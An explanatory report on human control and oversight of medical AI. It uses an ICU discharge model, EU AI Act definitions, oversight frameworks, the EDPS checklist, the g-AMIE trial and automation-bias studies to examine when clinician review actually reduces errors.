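# Human control of medical AI, in clinical use and during model training

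## What human control of a clinical algorithm means

A clinical algorithm is software, usually a trained model, whose output informs or makes a decision about a patient's care. Some algorithms mark suspicious areas on a scan, others estimate the risk that a patient will get worse, and a few trigger an action without human approval. Human control means that people can change what the software does and what happens to the patient. Lawmakers usually place that control at the moment of use, when a clinician reads the output and accepts or rejects it. But people also control the software by deciding what it learns, which patients' data it learns from, and when to retrain it.

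The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes a duty of human oversight, and most duties under the Act fall on either the provider or the deployer of an AI system. *Article 3* defines the provider as the party that builds a system, or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses the system under its own authority. In medicine, the provider is typically a company and the deployer a hospital, though a hospital that builds a model and runs it on its own wards can be both.

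In June 2021, two data protection bodies issued a joint opinion on the draft Act, addressing human control among many other subjects. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), an independent body made up mainly of the heads of the national data protection authorities, ensures that EU data protection law is applied consistently. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data and advises them on proposed laws.

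### One algorithm, from first data to retraining

Doctors in an intensive care unit (ICU) decide every day which patients can move to an ordinary ward. A patient who leaves too early may have to come back, and then faces a higher risk of death. Keeping a patient too long takes up an expensive bed that someone else may need more, as the Amsterdam intensivist Paul Elbers explained in NL Times' *Amsterdam hospital to use AI to guide ICU discharges in world's first* (2022).

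Suppose a company builds a model to help with this decision. The model uses a patient's record to calculate the percentage risk that the patient will come to harm after leaving the ICU. The example is invented, but a real product, Pacmed Critical, works in much the same way. Elbers and a colleague developed it with the Amsterdam firm Pacmed, and the Santeon group of seven Dutch teaching hospitals began introducing it in 2023.

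The company's staff first choose which hospitals' records to use, which years, and which patients to leave out, though a hospital can refuse to hand over its records. The exclusions can be large. De Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested and retrained Pacmed Critical at Leiden University Medical Center. They left out all of 2020 because covid had changed the patients and their care. They also removed 2,198 admissions that ended in a move to a medium care unit, 220 in which the patient received palliative care, and several other groups, which left 10,052 admissions. Users have little reason to trust a model on kinds of patients who were excluded from its training data.

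The next step is to choose the target, the quantity that the model learns to predict. No hospital record has a field for "could safely leave", so somebody has to pick an event to stand in for it. The Dutch team at Pacmed chose readmission to the ICU or unexpected death within seven days of discharge. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), a German study, uses readmission within three days. A patient who returns to the ICU on day five counts as a failed discharge under the Dutch definition but a safe one under the German. In the invented company, a data scientist and two hired intensivists choose the target in a meeting, and any of them could still change it easily at this point.

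Each past patient then needs a label, which is the answer the model learns from. Most of the labels here come straight from the record, since a readmission is recorded with a date and time. Someone must still judge which deaths were unexpected and how to handle patients who return after planned surgery (de Hond and colleagues treated each such return and the original stay as one continuous stay). For algorithms that read scans, the label is often entirely a clinician's opinion, so the clinicians who supply it shape the model directly.

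During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers it uses to turn a record into a percentage, so that its predictions fit the labels more closely. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. The data scientists choose the type of model, the measurements it may use and when to stop training, and they can ask others to inspect the result before anyone relies on it. Hegselmann and colleagues chose a type of model that people can read piece by piece, and involved clinicians in inspecting what it had learned.

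The next step is to test the model on patients whose records were not used in training. A common score is the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who came back or died than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Pacmed Critical scored 0.78 in Amsterdam, where its makers had developed it, and 0.72 in Leiden, although the patients at the two hospitals looked much alike. Its risk percentages were also unreliable in Leiden at first. The company can stop the model at this stage, and so can a hospital that runs its own test before buying. However, an AUC doesn't show whether doctors decide better with the model than without it, which takes a different kind of study. Veeva's clinical trial listing *Evaluation of clinical implementation of machine learning based decision support* describes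 one such study, in which the investigators planned to compare Pacmed Critical with the treatment team's routine judgement.

An independent assessor, known in EU law as a notified body, examines much medical software before it goes on sale. The hospital's management decides whether to buy it and which wards will use it. Someone at the software company or the hospital also sets the threshold, the level of risk below which the screen shows a patient as fit to leave.

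The intensivist at the bedside comes in only at this stage, when she reads the percentage, weighs it against what she knows of the patient, and follows or overrides it. She may well know things that the record lacks, as the researchers behind a newer Leiden discharge model pointed out in ICT&Health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026). Other people can oversee the algorithm too. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three layers of oversight. In real time, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. At the systemic layer, a developer tracks results across many patients to detect drift, a change in the model's performance over time. At the third layer, a compliance officer in the hospital can use patients' reports to order retraining.

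Whoever retrains a model can revisit every earlier choice. De Hond and colleagues retrained the Pacmed model on Leiden records, adding measurements of disease severity and the patient's specialty, and the AUC rose to 0.79. They also recalibrated it, a smaller change that rescales the predicted percentages to match patients' actual outcomes. The provider normally decides when to retrain or recalibrate, sometimes with a hospital's data team. Under the AI Act, an update is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

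Of all these decisions the bedside doctor makes one, over and over: what to do with a single output.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual terms for these arrangements have long been used in the debate on autonomous weapons. In European AI policy, their standard definitions come from the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, presented on 8 April 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission.

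The group defines human-in-the-loop as a person's ability to intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which it says is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Human-on-the-loop means that a person can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitors its operation afterwards. Human-in-command, the broadest of the three, means that a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

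In the discharge example, the intensivist who reads each percentage is in the loop. The data scientist who helped choose the seven-day target and now checks the model's accuracy every month is on the loop. The hospital's board is in command, because it can decline to buy the software, or can switch it off when a pandemic fills the unit with patients unlike those in the training data.

So the European definition of human-on-the-loop has included the design stage since 2019, but later writers have tended to leave it out. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite the guidelines, yet describe human-on-the-loop as people watching for anomalies in low-risk systems that run by themselves. *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation* similarly describes a person who monitors performance and may step in when a risk or an anomaly appears, so neither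 description includes the people who chose the target.

Medical authors mostly prefer the term "human in the loop", by which they usually mean a clinician who approves outputs. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians and other professionals who validate, refine or override a recommendation, and contrasts this with full automation. Computer scientists often mean something else. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of an annotator who repeatedly labels cases that a learning system selects because its predictions for them are the least certain. That person works on training and may never meet a patient. Hegselmann and colleagues listed "doctor-in-the-loop" among the keywords of a study in which clinicians inspected a trained model. A hospital that reports a human in the loop may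 therefore mean a doctor who signs off each discharge or a doctor who once labelled some records.

Baum and Laux propose redefining the terms by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default and the person can only correct it. They concentrate on systems in operation and treat a design choice that nobody can revisit as design, not human involvement. The expert group, however, counts intervention in the design cycle. The two views differ less for a model that its provider retrains every year, because the provider can revise the target each time.

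### Assistive and autonomous algorithms

An assistive algorithm gives information to a person, who then decides, while an autonomous algorithm's output takes effect unless somebody stops it. The AI Act applies to both, because its definition of an AI system includes machines with "varying levels of autonomy".

The discharge model described so far is assistive. If the hospital connected it to the bed-planning system, every patient with a risk below 3 per cent could go on a transfer list and be moved at noon unless a doctor objected. The model and its percentages would be the same, and a doctor could still say no. Baum and Laux draw the line between these two arrangements, which correspond to levels five and six on an established scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level six, it does so unless a person vetoes it within a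 limited time. They compare the approval to a gate and the veto to a switch. If the doctor is busy with an emergency and does nothing, the patient stays at level five but is moved at level six.

Whether an algorithm is assistive therefore depends on how a hospital uses it as much as on the software. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point about a tool that detects bleeding on head scans. Radiologists or emergency doctors normally review its flags, but if triage were fully automated, humans might have almost no part in the task. Requiring a doctor's approval does not guarantee oversight either. Baum and Laux do not count a doctor as an overseer if she clicks "approve" for every patient without the time or information to do otherwise, even though her approval is still required.

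### Control, oversight and responsibility

Control is the power to change what happens. Oversight is watching with the power to intervene, and Gaube and colleagues add that it must be deliberate and carried out by named people trained for the role. Responsibility means answering for the result. The three often occur together, but a single case can involve one without the others.

In March an engineer at the invented company raises the threshold for "fit to leave" from 4 to 6 per cent and releases the change in an update. One night in April the screen shows a seventy-year-old man with a 5 per cent risk as fit to leave. The night doctor, who has two admissions waiting, moves him to a ward. Two days later he is back in the ICU on a ventilator. The consultant in charge that week was at home when he was moved and learned of it in the morning, but she is the one who meets the family and answers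 the hospital's inquiry. In May the hospital's safety officer reviews recent readmissions, finds several like this one, and has the software switched off.

The engineer had control because her change decided what the night doctor saw, but she never watched the software in use and nobody has asked her to account for the outcome. The safety officer had oversight, which by definition includes some power to intervene. He could protect patients in June, but he had no control over this man's discharge in April and does not answer for it. The consultant had responsibility, though he did not see the percentage and could not have acted on it. Only the night doctor had a share of all three, which may be why people so easily confuse the terms when they talk about bedside care.

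The consultant's position worries researchers most. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, which creates an illusion of control. Kandikatla and Radeljić pass on a related warning that clinicians and even patients may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures that began in an opaque model.

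One remedy is to divide responsibility among those who develop, deploy and use the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, an article on decision support for endoscopists, argues that clinicians should not bear sole responsibility when they cannot inspect the training data, modify updates or detect drift. It would make developers responsible for stating the intended use, documenting the limits and validating updates, and healthcare organisations responsible for local evaluation, monitoring and incident response. Clinicians would be responsible for interpreting an output in light of the patient's condition. ICT&Health reported that the physician remains responsible for the discharge decision when using Pacmed Critical. Under the endoscopy article's division, the invented company would also be responsible for changing a threshold without testing it, and the hospital for not noticing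 until May.

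## What makes a clinician's oversight meaningful

The night doctor in the hypothetical hospital had the authority to keep the seventy-year-old man in intensive care, so the hospital formally had human oversight. But she was short of time and did not know about the new threshold. Researchers in medicine, computer science and philosophy have tried to identify what such oversight lacks, and they agree more than their different terms suggest.

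### Three accounts of the conditions

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary in which Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen list four conditions for meaningful oversight. Clinicians need to know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge its recommendations, and be able to intervene in practice. Van de Sande and his colleagues want hospitals to secure these conditions at every stage, from buying the software to retiring it, so that safety does not depend on each clinician's vigilance.

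Other medical papers list similar conditions. *Beyond Automation* includes escalation paths and audits, and warns that without such conditions a process with a human in the loop may still be led by the machine. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that each institution specify who the reviewer is, when she reviews, what she sees and how she records the review. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a Lancet article, is more pessimistic. It argues that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from really questioning an algorithm's output, so their presence in the loop offers mostly "symbolic reassurance".

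Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They then ask what a person must have in order to reduce risk reliably, and arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would reduce it.
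- Self-control: she can decide on that action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their proper weight.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. The account defines moral responsibility as meeting the first three, so an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. It follows that a hospital that denies a doctor the knowledge or the power to prevent a harm also loses its grounds for holding her morally responsible for it. This applies to the consultant who had to answer for a discharge she knew nothing about. People seem to sense this link between control and responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on the oversight of drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected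 to a crash than those who had one. Their feelings do not settle who was responsible, but an overseer who feels like a bystander may well fail to intervene.

The philosophical account is older and comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases it on the idea of "guidance control" from the literature on free will. The account has two conditions. Tracking requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Tracing requires that at least one person who designed the system or works with it have a proper moral understanding of what it does. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with physicians, applies both conditions to clinical decision support.

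In the discharge example, suppose a patient cannot speak and so could not call for help on an ordinary ward. That is a good reason to keep him where he is, but the model has no field for it. The arrangement satisfies tracking only if this reason can still change the outcome, either because someone adds it to the model or because a doctor takes it into account. Tracing is about the people behind the model. The engineer who raised the threshold was accepting more readmissions to free up beds. If he saw only a software setting, and nobody at the hospital knew of the change, no one understood that trade-off.

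Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, found 42 health-related publications from 2016 to 2021 that used the term "meaningful human control". Only 8 of them mentioned tracking and tracing, and 28 covered the whole concept in no more than a paragraph or two. Where authors said who was in control, they named clinicians 25 times, patients 5 times and designers 4 times, but they named designers 19 times as people who make control possible for others.

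Hille and colleagues therefore divide the work into enabling, enacting and evaluating control. In the invented hospital, the company and the management enable control, the doctor enacts it, and the safety officer evaluates it. They also warn of a "labelling gap", in which an organisation treats the label "meaningful human control" as proof that it may use a system. The hospital would have little reason to use a discharge model that is no better than its doctors' own judgement, even if the doctors had complete control over it.

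All three accounts require someone who understands what is going on and can change it. Van de Sande and colleagues list authority and practical ability separately, but both are forms of causal power. They also make time a separate condition, whereas Sterz and colleagues count a lack of time among the things that undermine knowledge. Only Sterz's group makes the overseer's state of mind and motives a condition. The philosophers are the only ones who ask whether the machine itself responds to the right reasons, and they allow the person who understands it to be a designer who never sees a patient.

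### "Meaningful" and "effective"

Writers on oversight use "meaningful" and "effective" loosely, and Sterz and colleagues treat them as synonyms. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing focused on real-time oversight, distinguishes them. It describes meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, by a person whom the organisation has enabled to monitor the system in substance, not just as a formality or symbolic gesture. Effective oversight has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm, but also by making decisions fairer, more reliable and easier to account for.

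The definitions overlap, since both refer to better decisions, but a hospital needs different evidence for each. It can check much of the first before any patient comes to harm, by looking at the rota, the doctor's permissions and the screen she works with. It can check the second only by tracking patient outcomes. Suppose an intensivist carefully studies every percentage and overrides some for sensible reasons, yet as many patients return to the ICU as before. Her review is more than a formality, but the hospital has no evidence that it is effective.

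Gaube and colleagues also judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they describe three levels of ambition. The lowest is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is more demanding because the person must recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. The highest is synergy, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone.

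### Removing one condition at a time

In a hypothetical case where everything is in order, an experienced intensivist has ten minutes for each patient whom a discharge model marks as fit to leave. She knows what the model's percentage means, what the threshold is and which kinds of patient the company left out of the training data. She may overrule the model and keep any patient, and the button for doing so works. She is rested, and nobody rewards her for freeing beds.

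A doctor who has twenty seconds per alert can make little use of her expertise. She can read a name and a percentage in that time, but she cannot open the record and walk to the bed. Sterz and colleagues point out that in extreme cases time pressure also removes causal power, because the chance to override is gone before anyone can take it. The time needed depends on the judgement. The EDPS observes that confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law. In the ICU, a doctor can quickly check that the software has the right patient, but she needs longer to judge whether the patient will manage without a ventilator nearby.

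Even with the ten minutes restored, the clinician may not know enough about the model. She reads the record closely and agrees that a 5 per cent risk sounds low, but she does not know that before March the software would have marked this patient as unfit to leave. Another hour would not help, because she has no way to find this out on the ward.

A nurse may have the time and knowledge to oversee a model but lack the power to override it. She has sat with the patient since the evening, has watched him become confused, and knows that the model doesn't take this into account. But the hospital allows only doctors to override the model, and the doctor on duty is busy with an emergency. If the software is connected to the bed-planning system, the patient will be discharged at noon anyway. Staff who have a formal right to override may also be kept from using it. The EDPS describes Polish employment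 offices that used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could change a category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a duty to report every override can have a similar effect if staff let a doubtful output stand to avoid explaining themselves.

A doctor can also have full authority to overrule the software but no means of doing so. Her override button may not be connected to anything, which Sterz's group calls a "pseudo-option". Or she may be free to ignore the software, but the hospital may have no other way to plan its beds. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists the ability to work safely without the system as a condition of meaningful oversight.

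Self-control is easy to lose on a hospital ward. An intensivist in the fourteenth hour of a shift may know what she should check and still fail to check it. Boredom can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job in which so little happens that anyone's mind would wander.

Finally, if the person who reviews discharges must also find a bed for the next admission, she has a strong incentive to accept a low percentage. The EDPS describes similar pressure in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff could have stopped incorrect notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees sent notices without reviewing them properly. The EDPS also cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 recruitment and lending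 professionals tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. The shorter medical list doesn't include intentions, although a hospital that is short of beds has good reason to worry about them.

Even a fully equipped intensivist cannot make up for a lack of understanding earlier, when the model was developed. If no one has considered that the seven-day target ignores patients who return on day nine, she can protect only those she happens to recognise as at risk.

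### What the overseer sees and does

How much a doctor can learn in ten minutes depends heavily on the interface. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had people oversee an AI before asking what they wanted from an interface. In each of four workshops, three people from psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline marks.

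Workshop participants asked for a clear description of their role, insight into what the AI can do and how it decides, a contribution that matters, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. Faas and colleagues used these requests and a psychological model of good work to develop twelve considerations for designers. No clinicians took part, and the workshops measured needs without testing how many errors a better screen would help people catch. But the participants' frustration matters because a bored or resentful reviewer is likely to lose both self-control and fitting intentions.

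The EDPS advises designers to keep the display simple without hiding important detail, show how confident the system is, and give people control early enough for them to react. Even the colours on the screen can lead someone to approve an output too quickly. Explanations of an output are harder to get right because they help people evaluate it but can also make them rely on it too much.

The order in which the doctor sees information also matters. If she sees a low risk percentage first, she may then notice mainly what fits it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The discharge software could ask her to enter "stay" or "go" before it shows the risk. This would take a few seconds per patient and leave a record of how often she changed her answer after seeing the risk. Sterz and colleagues cite research on a related method, which makes people think about a case for a while before deciding.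 It partly counters anchoring, but people like the system less.

### From conditions to hospital routine

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, turns the earlier briefing into controls that an organisation can tick off. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves and states that it is not a formal test of compliance. Nothing in it is specific to hospitals, but most of it would work in one.

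The EDPS gives no costs, so the table below contains rough estimates for five of the controls in the invented ICU. The estimates assume the ICU has twelve doctors, runs the model on 20 patients every morning and discharges 100 patients a month.

| Control | What the ICU would do | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Workload limit | Allow six minutes for each of the 20 patients every day | 730 |
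| Authority to halt the system | Write a rule and a plan for working without the software | About 20, once |
| Planted errors | Give each doctor two five-minute test cases a month, and spend one day a month preparing and discussing them | 120 |
| Sampled logs | Have a senior doctor spend 15 minutes on each of 10 past discharges a month | 30 |
| Tests without the algorithm | Have each doctor judge 20 past cases twice a year, at five minutes a case | 40 |

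A workload limit would take by far the most time, though not all of the 730 hours would be new, because doctors already think about these patients on the morning round. The EDPS also wants people to have no other tasks while they review. An ICU with one doctor at night cannot guarantee that, but it could stop the software from proposing discharges then.

The authority to halt the whole system, which the EDPS calls "stop-the-line" authority, causes almost no disruption until somebody uses it. Staff must be able to use it without fear of reprisal. In the invented case, the safety officer had the software switched off in May, but with this authority the night doctor could have done it in April. The disruption from stopping depends on how much work the software has taken over. Doctors who lose the discharge percentage go back to deciding as they did before, but a clinic that loses an AI history-taker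 needs people to take the histories.

The practice of testing operators with planted errors comes from security screening, where software inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images an operator is checking and tells her at once whether she caught them. In a hospital, a false percentage on a real patient's record could lead staff to move him. The EDPS recommends such tests only where they harm nobody and do not impair the operators' work. The ICU would therefore have to use invented patients or a separate copy of the software, and would probably need the company's help with either.

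The EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example rate for sampling logs. A random sample of that size easily misses rare errors. Suppose the raised threshold caused three wrong discharges among the 100 in April. The chance that a random sample of ten includes none of them is (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98), or about 73 per cent. The EDPS warns that sampling happens after the harm and misses everyone outside the sample, and it advises heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system is unsure. For this model, reviewing every readmission would be a better use of the senior doctor's time.

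Testing doctors without the model shows how well they decide unaided. A hospital needs to know this to tell whether the model helps, and repeated tests would also reveal whether the doctors' skill is fading.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests that organisations track how often staff override the system and how often they detect errors. The override rate alone does not show whether staff are using their own judgement. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have agreed with it or stopped thinking about it. A hospital can tell the difference among its own staff by planting errors in the system's output, because it knows in advance which outputs are wrong.

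The invented hospital could begin three of the five controls within weeks: the authority to halt, the sampled logs and the tests without the algorithm. Together they would take about 70 hours a year after the initial drafting. Another item on the checklist might have prevented the April discharge. The EDPS wants an organisation to reassess human oversight whenever a system changes, and nobody did so in March. The EDPS also says that an organisation should not put a system into use if people must constantly step in to keep it from causing harm.

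### A tested design: g-AMIE

A doctor on a ward has to review an AI's output while other patients wait. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a way to avoid this, in which an AI interviews the patient by text and a physician reviews the case later, when it suits her. The AI, g-AMIE, is a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE that is not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or personal treatment advice.

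The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced. One component interviews the patient, first with broad questions and then with ones that test a provisional list of diagnoses. Another checks each reply for personal medical advice before the patient sees it, and can rewrite it up to three times. After the conversation, a third component drafts a message to the patient and writes a clinical note in a standard format, with the patient's account, any measurements, an assessment and a plan.

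The physician then opens the "clinician cockpit", which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. All ten wanted the standard note, the full transcript and the ability to edit. She can change any part of the note or the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation, so the patient gets no diagnosis or plan without her approval.

For the trial, actors played patients in 60 written scenarios with known diagnoses. They went through each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the 20 early-career physicians and the 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants could not give advice. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing whether a human or the AI had taken the history. The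 researchers told these reviewers to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. A separate group of 19 independent physicians rated the results.

| Share of scenarios (per cent) | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal medical advice in the interview | 90.0 | 71.7 | 91.7 |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 81.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
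| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Raters judged overall quality after review favourably | 68.3 | 35.0 | 43.3 |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

g-AMIE did well as an interviewer and diagnostician. The last row is about the oversight itself, and there the result is much weaker. The reviewers' edits to g-AMIE's notes made the diagnosis better in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. Independent raters agreed with the reviewer's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3 per cent they thought that she had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7 per cent that she had too little information to send one.

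The reviewers' edits improved the recommendations for follow-up and consistently corrected details that the AI had made up. Vedadi and colleagues suggest reasons why the edits did not help more. The best drafts had the least room for improvement, and regression towards the mean could explain some of the decline after editing. The reviewers had no training for the task, and some edited with billing or other clinicians in mind, whereas the raters may have had different readers in mind. Seven reviewers interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding. They wanted options beyond the two offered at the end, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

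Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 per cent less of a physician's time than a complete consultation by text, but the comparison is only approximate because the figure for complete consultations comes from an earlier study. The trial also used actors instead of patients, and consulting by text ruled out physical examinations. Physicians are used to giving advice as they take a history, so the ban on doing so probably made the human groups look worse than they are. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the trial and employs its authors.

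The reviewing physicians met most of the conditions set out above. They had the full transcript, complete authority over the text and no patient in front of them, yet their edits did not reliably improve the diagnosis. They may have lacked epistemic access, because they could not ask the patient questions. The definition by Sterz and colleagues allows this explanation, since it requires "sufficient" knowledge and deliberately makes the amount depend on context. But the same explanation could be given for any disappointing result, so a hospital also has to measure what its reviewers change and whether the changes help. The g-AMIE team could do this because it kept each note before and after editing and knew the correct diagnosis. A hospital can also keep both versions, but it will often learn the correct diagnosis only weeks later, if at all.

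## How often clinicians catch a model's errors, and whether care should depend on it

A clinician who reviews a model's output can correct an error or replace a correct output with a wrong one. The physicians who edited g-AMIE's notes worsened the diagnosis more often than they improved it. Whether review protects patients depends on how often each happens and how often the model is wrong.

### When review reduces errors

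Suppose a model is wrong in a share p of cases. The clinician catches and corrects a share c of its errors, and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs. Her review changes the error rate from p to p(1 − c) + f(1 − p), the errors she misses plus the errors she introduces. So review reduces errors only when cp is greater than f(1 − p).

If a model errs in 5 per cent of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors. A clinician who catches 40 per cent of them corrects 20 and leaves 30. If she also wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, she adds 28.5 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58.5. To avoid increasing the total, she would have to catch at least 57 per cent of the model's errors or wrongly override no more than 2.1 per cent of its correct outputs.

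If clinicians keep catching the same share of a model's errors (c) and wrongly changing the same share of its correct outputs (f), the net benefit of their review falls as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

| Model's error rate (per cent) | Errors in 1,000 cases without review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors with review |
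|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 29.4 | 41.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

The break-even point is an error rate of f/(c + f), here about 7 per cent. Below that rate, the hospital would have fewer errors if nobody reviewed the model's output.

In practice c and f will probably change too. A doctor who seldom sees a mistake has less reason to override the model, which may lower f, but she also has less reason to look closely, which may lower c. Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In the discharge example, wrongly overriding "fit to leave" keeps a bed occupied for a day or two, while missing a wrong "fit to leave" may mean the patient goes back on a ventilator. At an error rate of 5 per cent, review is worthwhile if each error the doctor catches would have done at least 1.43 times as much harm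 as each error she introduces. An intensivist would probably say that the difference in harm is at least that large.

The formula compares a model whose output is reviewed with the same model working alone, but most trials compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't. A doctor may do better with the software than without it and still do worse than the software alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer of CORA, a language-model assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA was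 right 87.5 per cent of the time.

| Who answers | Wrong answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 215 |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 128 |
| CORA alone | 92 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases, so p in the formula was 12.5 per cent. The physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those 92 cases, so c was 34 per cent. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, so f was 10 per cent. In 61 of those 67 cases, they had started with a wrong answer and not adopted CORA's. With these values of c and f, review would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time. Exam questions favour the software, though, because everything relevant is in the text and there is no patient to examine.

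Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the citations did not support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought the citations did. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. CORA shows its sources so that doctors can check its answers, but in these cases doctors often thought the sources supported a wrong answer.

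### Clinicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) regards a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of this bias. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

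At those rates, the inexperienced readers would have got about 15 of the 40 test mammograms wrong, compared with 12 for the suggestions. The very experienced readers would have made about as many errors as the suggestions did. But as Sánchez notes, the study used no real software, the error rate was far higher than in systems that hospitals use, and nobody's health was at stake. The study therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it can't be used to estimate how often this will happen in a particular hospital.

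A model can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the English breast-screening service each read 60 examinations, with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 per cent without prompts to 39 per cent with them. The researchers had deliberately included many such cases and tested only ten readers. But the finding matters for any system that flags problems, because hospitals tend to record the alerts that staff wrongly accept but not the places where staff stopped looking.

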